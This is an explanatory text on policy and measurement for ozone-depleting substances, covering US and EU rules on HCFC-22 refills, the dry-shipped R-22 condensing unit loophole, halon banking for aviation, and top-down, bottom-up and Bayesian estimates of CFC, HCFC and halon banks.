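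Several environmental groups and reclaimers wanted the allowances to end sooner, or at once. The EPA refused because it feared that owners would rush to replace equipment without considering their options, and it wanted some stock to remain after 2020. It also issued allowances to produce about 28,000 tonnes a year, far more than the domestic market could take, so that US plants could export. It argued that these exports might displace output from foreign factories that did not control their emissions of HFC-23, a by-product with a strong warming effect.

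The treaty would have allowed the United States about 1,400 tonnes of new HCFC-22 a year from 2020, but the EPA chose to allow none. *The 2020 HCFC Allocation and Other Updates* (2019), the EPA's summary of its rule for 2020 to 2029, shows the remaining allowance going to two less damaging gases, HCFC-123 and HCFC-124. Owners of HCFC-22 air conditioners may use stockpiled and reclaimed gas for as long as it lasts.

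| Rule | New gas for refills | Stockpiled virgin gas | Recovered gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, CFCs in developed countries from 1996 | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Treaty, HCFCs in developed countries, 2020–2029 | 0.5% of baseline a year | Allowed | Allowed |
| United States, HCFC-22 from 2020 | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU, HCFCs, 2010–2014 | None | Banned | Allowed |
| EU, HCFCs from 2015 | None | Banned | Banned |

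The EU rule gives owners of leaky machines a strong reason to replace them. It also prevents smuggled gas from being passed off as legal refill gas, because no HCFC refills were legal after 2014. But it leaves recovered HCFCs with no refill market inside the EU, so technicians have little reason to drain machines carefully beyond the law and the customer's payment. The US rule preserves a market for recovered gas, but it allows a leaking air conditioner to be refilled and kept running for decades.

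### Air conditioners sold empty

A rule for "existing" equipment must specify how much of a machine an owner can replace before it counts as new. This question soon arose in the United States. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009), which took effect on 1 January 2010, banned the sale of air conditioners containing HCFC-22 and of parts already filled with it, but not of empty parts.

Most American homes with central cooling have a split system, with an indoor coil and an outdoor condensing unit that contains the compressor. The EPA classed the condensing unit as a component. In mid-2010 some manufacturers began shipping new HCFC-22 condensing units "dry", meaning without refrigerant. A technician could connect one to the old indoor coil, fill the system on site, and treat the job as a repair.

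A dry unit was a cheap alternative to a complete new system, and it sold well. ACHR News' *Carrier Asks EPA to Stop Dry R-22 Units*, from June 2011, reports industry estimates that dry units might make up 10 to 20 per cent of that year's sales, possibly 700,000 units (R-22 is the trade's name for HCFC-22). If each system held 3 kilograms of refrigerant, a figure assumed for illustration, 700,000 systems would contain 2,100 tonnes, more than the whole US allowance for 2019.

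Carrier, one of the largest manufacturers, petitioned the EPA to close the gap. It argued that the condensing unit accounts for 80 per cent of a system's cost and technology, so replacing it is close to buying a new air conditioner. Carrier had restarted production of HCFC-22 units after competitors did so, and said it would support a ban that applied to everyone. In August 2011 Carrier and four other leading manufacturers made the request together, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *“Loophole” in the US HCFC-22 phase-out plan*.

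The trade association AHRI had also asked the EPA to act. In November 2009 AHRI classed HCFC-22 systems as discontinued from the start of 2010, and their listings in its directory of certified products were due to end on 31 December 2010. After the EPA made clear that it would keep allowing dry units, which are shipped without refrigerant, AHRI reversed the decision in November 2010, so dry units stayed in the directory. A new outdoor unit wastes energy when paired with an old indoor coil, and AHRI estimated that such mismatched systems would add 2.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if dry units took 10 per cent of shipments.

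The argument for keeping dry units legal is that they may replace other repairs. An owner whose compressor fails can replace just the compressor, rather than buy a dry unit, and keep the old system running on HCFC-22. If most buyers of dry units would otherwise have done this, a ban would save little HCFC-22. If they would have bought a system that uses a different refrigerant, each sale adds perhaps another decade or more of demand for HCFC-22. The EPA asked twice for figures that would distinguish these cases and received mostly arguments about whether to have a ban. In its 2014 Federal Register notice, the agency said it would use its legal powers to collect shipment data, and it left the units on sale.

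Energy rules later added to the pressure on dry units. According to Arkema, the Department of Energy had dry-shipped HCFC-22 units in mind when it designed a test for outdoor units sold without a matching indoor coil, and it extended the test to a similar group of products in 2017.

The treaty does not settle the question either, because an empty condensing unit contains no controlled substance, and the text restricts the servicing tail to equipment "existing" on a date without defining how much of it an owner may replace. The EPA's newer rules on HFCs, the gases that replaced HCFCs, also allow repairs. ACHR News' *EPA Issues Final Rule on HFC Phasedown* reports that compressors, coils and other components for repairing older systems may stay on sale indefinitely. Complete new home systems using the restricted HFCs originally had to be installed by 1 January 2025. In May 2026 the EPA (2026)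 dropped that deadline for home and light commercial equipment that manufacturers had made or imported before 2025.

### Whether refilling adds emissions

Servicing leaking equipment adds to emissions. A refill only replaces gas that has already escaped, but the machine keeps leaking, so the new gas escapes too. If an owner keeps a machine full for ten years, it releases as much gas in that time as technicians add to it.

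Scrapping the machine stops the leak, but a careless scrap dealer can release all the remaining refrigerant in an afternoon. Whether scrapping or continued use releases less depends on the leak rate and on how much gas is recovered at the end. The illustrative figures below assume two systems that each hold 500 kilograms: a tight chiller that loses 2 per cent of its refrigerant a year and a supermarket system that loses 20 per cent.

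| Choice | Chiller releases (kg) | Supermarket system releases (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap now, vent everything | 500 | 500 |
| Scrap now, recover 80% | 100 | 100 |
| Refill for ten years, then recover 80% | 200 | 1,100 |
| Refill for ten years, then vent everything | 600 | 1,500 |

If the owner would recover the same share of the charge now or later, scrapping now always releases less. Waiting can release less only if recovery, as a share of the full charge, improves by more than the yearly leak rate multiplied by the number of years. The chiller leaks 2 per cent a year, so over ten years recovery would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points. For the supermarket system it would have to rise by more than 200 points, which is impossible. That system leaks its whole charge in five years, and better recovery after that cannot make up for the loss.

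So early scrapping is a real danger for tight equipment in places with poor recovery, and a weak excuse for refilling leaky equipment.

The effect of a refill on emissions also depends on where the gas came from. A tonne of tail gas or newly made smuggled gas adds a tonne to the amount that can escape. Refilling with a tonne recovered from an old chiller only delays its release if it would otherwise have been vented, but adds to emissions if it would otherwise have been destroyed. Using stockpiled virgin gas also adds to emissions if the gas would otherwise have been destroyed. Until someone pays to destroy it, that gas will sit in cylinders or end up in machines.

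In the Federal Register notice, the EPA defended continued refilling partly by arguing that it improves recovery. HCFC-22 has a price as long as equipment uses it, the agency said, and technicians are less likely to vent gas they can sell. US law already banned knowingly venting refrigerant, but firms' complaints that venting rose when prices fell implied that the ban was not enough by itself. The EPA's argument supports refilling with recovered gas but not a generous supply of new gas, which lowers the price that is supposed to pay for recovery. The agency acknowledged that a high price could also make illegal imports more attractive.

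The treaty leaves national governments to control leaks. In November 2025, the parties ordered a study of used gas in a decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. In the same decision, they noted the importance of avoiding emissions during servicing and at the end of a machine's life, but they set no limit on those emissions.

National rules on leaks have also been loose. In 2014 some commenters asked the EPA to lower its leak-rate threshold of 35 per cent a year and to extend its rules to systems holding less than 50 pounds of refrigerant. A supermarket system just under that threshold could lose its entire charge about every three years and be refilled each time. The agency has since lowered the threshold.

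## Halons: meeting a need from existing stock

Developed countries stopped making halons at the start of 1994. They allowed no new gas for refilling fire systems because the parties had judged that existing cylinders held enough for essential uses. Airliners still depend on that stock for halon 1301, which is used to fight fires in cargo holds and engines, and the supply may run out in the 2030s.

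### The essential-use test

In 1992 the parties agreed when they would allow new production after a phase-out date. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* treats the use and the production separately. A use is essential only if

- it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life, and
- no available alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

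The parties may then allow new production for that use only if

- users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions, and
- existing stocks of banked or recycled gas cannot supply enough of it at sufficient quality, bearing in mind what developing countries need.

An aircraft engine's fire system could therefore count as essential and still get no new halon, because a dealer had recycled halon to sell.

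A government that wants an exemption must nominate the use at least six months before the parties' meeting if the gas is a halon, or nine months before it for other gases. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel recommends how much gas the use needs and for how long, and identifies any gas already made that could supply it. It must also advise which approved uses no longer qualify.

The parties first applied the test to halons in 1993. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, UNEP's executive director urged them to accept a recommendation that no exemptions were necessary. They accepted it in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/14*, which set the production needed for essential uses in developed countries in 1994 at zero. They reasoned that most applications had feasible alternatives and that existing stocks held enough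 halon of sufficient quality. The decision therefore relied on old halon for the remaining applications. The parties refused exemptions again for 1995 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/8*.

The same test allowed some CFC production to continue for asthma inhalers, which needed propellant pure enough to breathe. Recycled refrigerant was not pure enough. The Ozone Secretariat's handbook on nominations includes a form for asthma inhalers and a decision on exemptions for 2005 and 2006.

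Even if the world has enough halon in stock, a particular buyer may not be able to get any. At their 1993 meeting, the parties also ordered a study of whether developing countries could obtain enough recycled halon at affordable prices (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision V/16*). They asked a UNEP office to keep a list of halon banks that had gas for sale (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision V/15*).

### How a halon bank works

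In the fire protection trade, a "halon bank" usually means an organisation that collects and resells the gas, rather than all the halon in existence. To avoid confusion, such an organisation is called a "banking scheme" here. A scheme that handles the gas itself works in six steps.

1. **Removal.** A technician disables the trigger first, because a fixed system can empty its cylinders in about ten seconds. The technician then caps the valve and usually sends the whole cylinder to a plant, where staff transfer the gas through sealed equipment.
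2. **Testing.** A laboratory checks a sample for other gases, water, acid and residue. The international standard for halon 1301 requires a purity of at least 99.6 per cent.
3. **Reclamation.** The plant separates out the nitrogen that manufacturers add to push halon 1301 out quickly, then filters and dries the gas. Halon mixed with another halon or a refrigerant may need distillation. If a batch still fails the standard, the scheme sends it for destruction.
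4. **Storage.** The gas goes into tanks or large cylinders, which staff check for leaks.
5. **Sale.** In countries that restrict halon, the buyer must show that its use is on the national list of critical uses. Elsewhere the seller only has to find a customer.
6. **Record-keeping.** Staff weigh gas in and out and keep a purity certificate for each batch. If a scheme starts the year with 100 tonnes, takes in 40, sells 30 and destroys 5, it should finish with 105. If it has only 104, a tonne has leaked or gone missing.

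Other schemes never hold any gas and only put sellers in touch with buyers, who then have to arrange the testing.

In 2009 European aviation regulators found that a British supplier had sold contaminated halon 1211 for the hand-held extinguishers in aircraft cabins. Contaminated halon looks the same as pure halon, so a crew might not discover the fault until there was a fire.

### Three policies for systems already installed

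Ending halon production left open what owners should do with systems that still worked. In 1995 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/12* set out voluntary steps that the parties recommended to developed countries. Systems that met the first half of the essential-use test, on need and alternatives, counted as "critical" and could keep using halon. The parties asked governments to consider decommissioning all other systems as soon as technically and economically feasible and, where they could, to stop using halon to test equipment and train staff.

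Two years later the parties returned to the question in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/21*. The treaty's scientific panel had ranked decommissioning and destroying halon as the second most useful further step for protecting the ozone layer. The technical panel had thought it feasible but premature. The parties asked the technical panel to look again at early decommissioning, including its safety, emissions and cost, and at what to do with the halon removed.

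By 1998 the scientific panel ranked the complete elimination and destruction of halons 1211 and 1301 first. The technical panel concluded that owners could "by definition" decommission all non-critical systems, subject to costs and benefits. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/7*, the parties asked every country for a national or regional halon strategy, and developed countries were to submit theirs by July 2000. Each country was to consider a target date for decommissioning non-critical systems, but the parties did not set one.

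The United States let owners keep their systems and refill them with recycled halon, whether or not the use was critical. In 1993 users and suppliers set up the Halon Recycling Corporation, a non-profit that matched sellers with buyers, and the Defense Department built up its own reserve. A 1998 EPA rule banned releasing halon during servicing, testing, training and disposal. Otherwise the policy relied on price. A company that replaced the system in its computer room, for example, could sell the halon to an airline's supplier.

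The 2000 EU regulation that set the HCFC refill bans also required owners to decommission halon systems by the end of 2003, except for a list of critical uses that included aircraft, some military equipment and the Channel Tunnel. In 2010 the European Commission set a cut-off date for putting halon in new equipment for each listed use, and an end date, between 2013 and 2040, for removing it from existing equipment. For aircraft cargo compartments, these dates were 2018 and 2040.

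From the mid-1990s, it was illegal in Australia to keep a halon system or extinguisher without approval for an essential use. The government had set up the National Halon Bank in 1993 to collect the gas. The bank kept a reserve for users such as the armed forces and aviation, and destroyed surplus halon in a plasma arc, an electric discharge hot enough to break the molecules apart.

| | United States | European Union | Australia |
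|---|---|---|---|
| Non-critical systems | Owners may keep and refill them | Decommissioning by end of 2003 | Possession banned without approval |
| Critical uses | No special status needed | Listed, with end dates to 2040 | Approved case by case |
| Who collects the gas | Private recyclers | Mostly private recyclers | National bank |
| Main incentive to give it up | Sale price | Legal deadline | Legal ban and a place to send it |

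It is hard to rank these policies by the emissions they prevented, because the most detailed recent inventory, from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), divides the world's halon 1301 mainly by type of user, and Japan is the only country it lists separately. But its assumed loss rates are much higher for installed systems than for reserve storage. In most of the scenarios that set a rate for buildings and other installed systems, it is 3 per cent a year, compared with 0.1 per cent for storage. At those rates, 100 tonnes left in installed systems for 30 years without refills would shrink to about 40 tonnes, and 100 tonnes in storage to about 97.

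Decommissioning equipment early and storing the gas would therefore have helped both the ozone layer and the users who later needed the gas. The drawbacks are the cost of replacing working fire systems and the risk that careless contractors release the gas during removal. The US approach avoided the replacement cost but left much of the future supply in systems that leak. Price incentives also do little to bring in extinguishers forgotten in sheds. A ban and a collection point work better for those.

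### Why aircraft still need halon 1301

Halon 1301 puts out fires at a concentration of around 5 per cent in air, so an aircraft can carry a small, light supply. It also works in the cold and leaves no residue on equipment. Cargo compartments are the hardest case, because the crew cannot reach a fire there during flight. The system has to knock down the flames and keep them suppressed until the aircraft lands, which can take hours on an ocean crossing.

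The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that aircraft engines and cargo compartments still depend on halon 1301. The leading candidate to replace it in cargo compartments is a blend of carbon dioxide and 2-BTP, a bromine compound that breaks down quickly in the lower atmosphere. In US government tests, 2-BTP alone made a simulated aerosol-can explosion worse when its concentration was too low, which is one reason for blending it. In 2026 the EPA listed the blend as acceptable for engines and cargo compartments, subject to conditions. That ruling covers health and the environment, and aviation authorities must still certify any equipment that uses the blend.

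Europe may restrict the same chemical under a proposed EU ban on a wide range of persistent fluorinated compounds known as PFAS. A March 2026 draft opinion from a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommends a 12-year exemption for 2-BTP in hand-held aircraft extinguishers, but none for the blend in cargo compartments, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a conference news service, reported in *Highlights and images for 15 July 2026* (2026) that delegates welcomed the approval of 2-BTP by some countries, and that developing countries stressed that any replacement must be affordable.

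Aviation has missed deadlines for replacing halons before. In 2007, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, resolved to consider requiring replacements in new aircraft designs, including their engines, from about 2011, and in the hand-held extinguishers of newly built aircraft from about 2014. The Ozone Secretariat recorded these dates in a later decision on halons. ICAO also planned to require replacements in the cargo compartments of designs submitted for approval after about 2024. No replacement was ready, so in 2025 its assembly asked for a proposal for a new date.

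Even a successful deadline would reduce halon use only slowly, because it would apply only to new designs. Manufacturers could keep building existing models with halon, and an aircraft delivered in 2035 might fly until 2060. An industry working group estimates that new aircraft will need 119 to 220 tonnes of halon 1301 a year over the next two decades, most likely 175 tonnes. The group puts the average at about 190 kilograms for a wide-body jet and just under 50 for a narrow-body jet. Halon recovered from retired aircraft could meet part of this demand.

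### How much is left

In Decision XXXVII/4 (November 2025), the parties asked the technical panel to work with ICAO on a new estimate. In its May 2026 report, the panel estimated the world total at 31,661 tonnes of halon 1301, divided as follows.

| Where the halon 1301 is | 2022 estimate (tonnes) | 2026 estimate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16,455 | 16,359 |
| Military systems | 2,250 | 2,250–3,300 |
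| Halon in military storage | 1,992 | 992–2,616 |
| Oil and gas, including reserves | 1,500 | 1,851 |
| Nuclear, including reserves | 492 | 500 |
| Aircraft | 4,001 | 1,574–3,112 |
| Aviation stocks | 90 | 90 |
| Ships | 199 | 83 |
| Computer facilities and other available halon | 7,331 | 4,170–8,592 |
| **Total** | **34,310** | **31,661** |

More than half of the existing stock is in Japan. The panel's forecasts depend on the much smaller amount it calls available, meaning halon that other users could obtain. The rest is in "enduring uses", whose owners intend to keep their systems. When one of those systems leaks or goes off by mistake, its owner refills it from the available halon, so the available amount shrinks while the amount in enduring uses barely changes. Between the 2015 and 2022 estimates, the world total fell by about 7,700 tonnes and the available amount by about 7,900.

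| Year of estimate | World total (tonnes) | Available (tonnes) | Run-out date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | 31,661 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

Until 2026, each new estimate of when halon stocks will run out moved both ends of the range earlier. The latest estimate moves the early end one year later and the late end ten years earlier. The panel summarises it as 2035, give or take four years.

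The panel ran 20 scenarios to reach these dates. In each, it assumed annual loss rates for most kinds of user and calculated the remaining rate needed to match average total emissions from 2015 to 2024. In one scenario, oil and gas systems lose 1 per cent a year, reserves 0.1 per cent and other installed systems 3 per cent, so aircraft must lose 12.1 per cent, or about 300 tonnes a year. The available halon then runs out in 2035, and releasing other users' reserves delays this by only one year.

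All 20 scenarios together span 2030 to 2042. The panel narrowed this range by rejecting scenarios with loss rates it considered implausible, such as 19.2 per cent a year from aircraft, so the narrower range depends partly on expert judgement about leaks. In many scenarios, the aircraft rate is also calculated as a remainder, so any error about buildings or military systems affects it. The panel has begun comparing the locations of maintenance sites, where technicians remove halon from aircraft, with maps of emissions inferred from air measurements. Some European sites are at or near halon hot spots, and others are not.

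The estimate for aircraft is uncertain too. It fell from 4,001 tonnes in 2022 to at most 3,112 in 2026, largely because of the industry's new count of what its aircraft carry. A 2015 study expected scrapped ships to yield 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but the latest data from Bangladesh and India show 22 tonnes in three years. The panel has found that owners often remove the cylinders before scrapping to supply their other ships, thieves take some, and some ports require the cylinders to be removed before the last voyage. The halon that owners keep for their own ships still exists, but other buyers cannot count on it.

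### Destroy the surplus or keep it

In 1998 the parties asked countries to plan for the end of halon use, but in 2024 they urged them not to destroy any recovered halon that could be reclaimed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/7* explains that supplies for fire safety might fall short within a decade, and that destruction would bring the shortage sooner. It also asks countries to reconsider restrictions on trade in recovered halon. Recovered halon can count as hazardous waste under a separate treaty, the Basel Convention, and the importing country must then consent before it is shipped. In 2025 the parties listed the deliberate destruction of halon 1301 for carbon credits among the threats to supply.

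There is still a strong case for destroying halon that has no future use. Halon 1301 has an ozone depletion potential of 10 and, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a warming effect 7,140 times that of carbon dioxide. Unwanted halon in an ageing system will probably escape eventually, and the longer it stays there, the less remains to destroy.

The case for keeping existing halon depends on whether anyone would make more when supplies run out. As with the treaty's credit for destroyed gas, destroying halon permanently benefits the ozone layer only if nobody makes more to replace it. If a company destroys a tonne today and a factory makes another for aircraft in 2036, society pays for both destruction and manufacture, and any leaks at the factory add to emissions.

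The dispute is over how much of the remaining halon is surplus. New aircraft would take about 175 tonnes a year, and replacing losses from existing ones would take about 300 in the scenario above. At 475 tonnes a year, aviation would use up the available halon in 9 to 18 years, even if nobody else bought any. Recycling halon from retired aircraft would make it last longer, as would faster adoption of a replacement. On present evidence, the available stock contains little or no surplus of reclaimable halon 1301, and the parties were right to discourage its destruction. That argument does not apply to badly contaminated gas, which no airline could use.

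New halon production is already under discussion. In 2025, aircraft manufacturers asked ICAO to explore an essential-use nomination to cover the period until a replacement for halon in cargo holds is ready, and the ICAO assembly's resolution that year mentions such a nomination. Producing 475 tonnes of halon a year would add 4,750 ODP-tonnes to annual consumption, more than five times the yearly HCFC servicing tail for all Article 5 countries.

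Such a nomination would not fit Decision IV/25 well. Governments nominate their own countries' needs, but airlines buy aircraft, fill them with halon and service them around the world. The technical panel warns that no single government can work out how much halon its aviation needs each year. Applicants would also have to show that they had taken every economically feasible step to limit emissions, which would be difficult if aircraft lose around a tenth of their halon each year.

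Decision IV/25 allows new production only when existing stocks of "banked or recycled" halon are insufficient, and it does not specify whether halon in a working fire system counts. Japan's 16,359 tonnes would cover aviation's 475 tonnes a year for more than 30 years, but this halon protects property whose owners have no obligation to give it up. If installed halon counts, the parties could refuse new production while Japanese systems remain full, but airlines would get that halon only if Japan's government ordered its removal or buyers paid owners enough to replace their systems.

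## Measuring the bank

The amount of halon 1301 still in equipment is easy to measure, because a few kinds of user own most of it and can estimate what they hold. CFCs and HCFCs went into millions of refrigerators, air conditioners and wall panels that nobody registered, so scientists have to infer how much remains from reported production, the amount in the air, and how buyers used each year's output.

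Estimates of a bank's size depend heavily on how researchers combine the underlying figures. The treaty's 2018 scientific assessment found that the CFC-12 bank was already empty, but *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) concluded that old equipment still held some CFC-12.

### Production minus emissions

The top-down method subtracts everything that has escaped from everything that factories have made:

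Bank(T) = total production up to year T − total emissions up to year T

The production figures come from industry surveys and from countries' reports under the treaty. Nobody can measure the world's emissions directly, so scientists calculate them from the concentration of the gas in the air, which NOAA and a second network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, monitor. The atmosphere destroys a nearly constant share of a gas each year. If the concentration holds steady anyway, new emissions must be making up the loss. With C for the concentration, τ for the gas's lifetime in years and A for a constant that converts tonnes into concentration:

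C(t+1) = e^(−1/τ) × C(t) + A × Emissions(t)

Rearranging gives the emissions:

Emissions(t) = [C(t+1) − e^(−1/τ) × C(t)] ÷ A

A modest error in the lifetime can change the result substantially. Suppose the air holds a steady 5 million tonnes of a gas. If the lifetime is 45 years, the atmosphere destroys 2.2 per cent a year, so emissions must be about 110,000 tonnes a year. If the lifetime is 62.9 years, the figures are 1.6 per cent and about 79,000 tonnes. Over 30 years the difference adds up to more than 900,000 tonnes.

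Top-down estimates of the CFC-11 bank depend heavily on the atmospheric lifetime assumed for the gas. Using 45 years, the figure in an assessment published in 2003, Lickley and colleagues calculated that the bank had run out by 2010. When they used newer estimates, which change over time and average 62.9 years, close to a million tonnes remained.

The method is just as sensitive to the production figures. When the team raised reported CFC-11 production by 5 per cent, the estimated bank in 2011 grew by about 50 per cent. A 10 per cent increase roughly doubled it. This is because the bank is a small difference between two large totals, production and emissions. If factories made 100 tonnes and 90 have escaped, 10 are left, but if they made 105, 15 are left, which is 50 per cent more.

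The reports probably understate production. Companies are more likely to leave out output than to invent it, and the reports exclude gas that escaped at the factory before sale. Countries did, however, have a reason to overstate their production in the base year, because the treaty set later limits as a percentage of that year's figure.

### Counting equipment

The bottom-up method starts with sales. Analysts estimate how much gas went into each kind of product each year and how fast that product leaks, and then carry the total forward:

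Bank(t) = (1 − release fraction) × Bank(t−1) + (1 − share emitted at once) × Production(t)

The release fraction is the share of the existing bank that escapes in a year. The "share emitted at once" is the part of new production that escapes in its first year, for example while a technician fills a machine. The gas that escapes is the year's emissions:

Emissions(t) = release fraction × Bank(t−1) + share emitted at once × Production(t)

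Suppose foam contains 1,000 tonnes of gas and leaks 3 per cent of what remains each year, and nobody makes any more. After one year 970 tonnes are left, and after two years 941. After 20 years the bank is 1,000 × 0.97²⁰, or about 544 tonnes. If factories had made another 100 tonnes in the first year and 7 per cent of that had escaped at once, the bank at the end of the year would have been 970 + 93 = 1,063 tonnes, and emissions would have been 30 + 7 = 37 tonnes.

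Analysts repeat the calculation for each use and add up the results. *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equations, and its supplement lists the leak rates the analysis started from. The table gives some of these rates. Its last column shows the result of applying the later-year rate for 20 years to 1,000 tonnes already in equipment.

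| Gas and use | Escapes in first year | Escapes in each later year | Left after 20 years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22, serviced cooling systems | 6% | 10% | 122 |
| CFC-12, serviced cooling systems | 7% | 9.5% | 135 |
| CFC-12, factory-sealed refrigerators | 2% | 4.9% | 368 |
| Halon 1301, fire systems | 5% | 4% | 442 |
| CFC-11, insulating foam | Not given | 3.7% | 474 |

Unlike the top-down method, a bottom-up count shows where the gas is, which a government needs to know to collect any of it. But the calculation does not require the result to match measured atmospheric concentrations. Analysts have used these only as a rough check, so a mistake about sales or leak rates can persist for decades.

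In 2005 an inventory for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and TEAP put the banks far higher than the top-down estimates in the ozone assessment of the time. The next year TEAP suggested that part of the gap would close if the gases lasted longer in the atmosphere than scientists had assumed. Longer lifetimes would mean that less gas had been emitted and more was still in equipment. Later modelling of the stratosphere supported the suggestion.

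### The hybrid in the ozone assessments

The ozone assessments, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) publishes for the treaty's parties, then adopted a compromise. They took the bottom-up estimate for 2008 as a starting point and updated it with the top-down method:

Bank(T) = bottom-up bank in 2008 + reported production since 2008 − emissions since 2008

Starting from an estimate of the bank in 2008 limits the error from a wrong lifetime, because the error accumulates only from that year instead of from the 1950s. It can still become large. If the emissions estimate is 10,000 tonnes a year too high, the calculated bank will be 100,000 tonnes too small after ten years. The 2008 estimate also rested partly on a forecast, because analysts interpolated between figures for 2002 and 2015 in the 2005 inventory.

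A calculation of this kind led to the 2018 finding that no CFC-12 was left in equipment. Lickley and colleagues noted that this conclusion is sensitive to the gas's true lifetime. The hybrid method also cannot correct its inputs. If the calculated bank falls to zero while emissions continue, at least one input is wrong or someone is making new gas, but the method cannot show which.

### The Bayesian model

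Lickley's team kept the bottom-up equations but let every input vary, and used the air measurements to decide which values were credible. This Bayesian approach starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range as evidence comes in. The 2020 paper applied it to three CFCs. The 2022 paper extended it to ten gases, adding two more CFCs, three HCFCs and the two main halons.

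1. **Set the ranges.** For each gas and use, the team assigned a probability distribution to production, to the share emitted at once and to the release fraction. These starting distributions are called priors.
2. **Simulate.** A computer drew a million sets of inputs at random from the priors. For each set it ran the bottom-up equations from the early years of production to 2018 or 2019, calculating the bank, the emissions and the resulting concentration in the air.
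3. **Score.** Each simulated history received a weight that depended on how closely its concentrations matched the measured ones.
4. **Resample.** The computer drew 100,000 sets from the million, favouring those with high weights. The spread of banks in this second sample is the model's estimate, and its middle value is the best guess.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(inputs | measurements) ∝ P(measurements | inputs) × P(inputs)

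The probability of a set of inputs, given the measurements, is proportional to how well the inputs predict the measurements, multiplied by how plausible they were at the start. In a simplified version with one year of data, a simulation's weight is e^(−½(gap/σ)²), where the gap is the difference between the simulated and measured concentrations and σ is the typical error. For CFC-11 the team allowed σ to lie between 2 and 4 per cent. If σ is 3 per cent, a simulation that misses by 3 per cent gets a weight of 0.61 and one that misses by 6 per cent gets 0.14, compared with 1 for a perfect match. The full model compares all years together and assumes that an error in one year tends to carry over to the next.

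The approach cannot fully separate the size of the bank from the rate at which it leaks. Once production has stopped, emissions equal the bank multiplied by the release fraction, so 60,000 tonnes a year could come from 2 million tonnes leaking at 3 per cent or from 3 million tonnes leaking at 2 per cent. Atmospheric measurements from that year would be the same in either case. Data on earlier production and decades of concentration measurements make some combinations more likely than others. In the 2020 paper, however, larger banks still went with lower release fractions, so uncertainty about the leak rate also makes the size of the bank uncertain.

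### What the model found

In 2020 the team estimated that factories had made about 13 per cent more CFC-11 between 1955 and 2016 than earlier assessments had assumed (plus or minus 3 points). Its estimates of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 banks were larger than those in recent assessments and closer to the 2005 inventory, though they exceeded that too. Allowing for uncertainty in production and leak rates therefore removes much of the earlier disagreement between the top-down and bottom-up figures.

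The 2022 paper found the same pattern in eight of the ten gases, with inferred production clearly above reported production. The exceptions were CFC-113 and CFC-115. The middle estimates ranged from 9 per cent above reported production for CFC-12 to 50 per cent above for halon 1211. The paper's bank estimates were generally larger than other published ones.

Which substances make up most of the bank depends on the scale used to measure it. The shares below cover only ozone-depleting substances and use the potency values from the 2018 assessment.

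| Scale | Share of the bank |
|---|---|
| Mass | HCFCs 77%, CFCs and halons 23% |
| Ozone depletion potential | CFC-11 and CFC-12 together 46%, halons 46%, others 8% |
| Warming over 100 years | CFC-11 36%, HCFC-22 36%, CFC-12 14%, others 14% |

A programme that set its targets in tonnes would concentrate on HCFCs, which make up over three-quarters of the bank's mass but at most 8 per cent of its potential ozone damage. Halons make up a small share of the mass but nearly half the potential damage.

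The breakdown by use gives a rough idea of the reachable bank, the part that someone could collect at reasonable cost. Most CFC-11 is in insulating foam, where it is hard to recover. CFC-12 and HCFC-22 are mostly in cooling systems that technicians already open and refill. The team describes both gases as more readily recoverable, and together they account for half of the bank's warming potential. All the halon is in fire protection, and the team also counts it as recoverable.

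CFC emissions from spray cans and other quick-release uses peaked around 1990, and cooling equipment and foam then became the main sources. Up to 90 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced in the 1990s went into banks, according to the 2020 paper. Ending the fast-leaking uses first meant that a growing share of the remaining production went into products that would leak for decades.

### Objections and limits

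The claim that countries under-reported production depends partly on the model's starting assumptions. Lickley's formula for CFC-12 multiplies each year's reported production by 0.95 plus 0.2 times a random number with a median of 1. The typical starting guess is therefore 15 per cent above the reports, and the model excludes production more than 5 per cent below them. The air measurements lowered the CFC-12 estimate to 9 per cent above the reports. For halon 1211, the typical starting guess was 25 to 30 per cent above, and the measurements raised it to 50 per cent.

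The starting guess leans toward under-reporting, which is defensible because undercounting is more plausible than overcounting. But this makes the CFC-12 figure weak independent evidence of under-reporting. The halon 1211 figure is well beyond the starting guess, though that gas's lifetime is very uncertain, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

A gap between inferred and reported production also does not show that anyone hid output. One of the paper's anonymous referees pointed out that reported production is probably what a factory had left to sell, so a plant that makes 100 tonnes and loses 5 would report 95. The model treats the 95 tonnes as the plant's total output and deducts first-year losses from them, so it may add too little gas to the bank and then need extra production to make up for it. In their published reply, Lickley and colleagues agreed that factory leaks might explain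 some of the gap and said that nobody had measured them well.

Another referee questioned the concentrations. Gas escapes near the ground and takes time to mix upwards, so surface air contains more of it than the atmosphere does on average. The referee said the difference could in theory reach 20 per cent, but was smaller in most years and shrank as emissions fell. A model that uses surface concentrations as the average will overestimate emissions, and therefore production and banks. The team had corrected for this with a single factor of 1.07 for all gases and years. It acknowledged that the true factor varies and that its results depend on this assumption.

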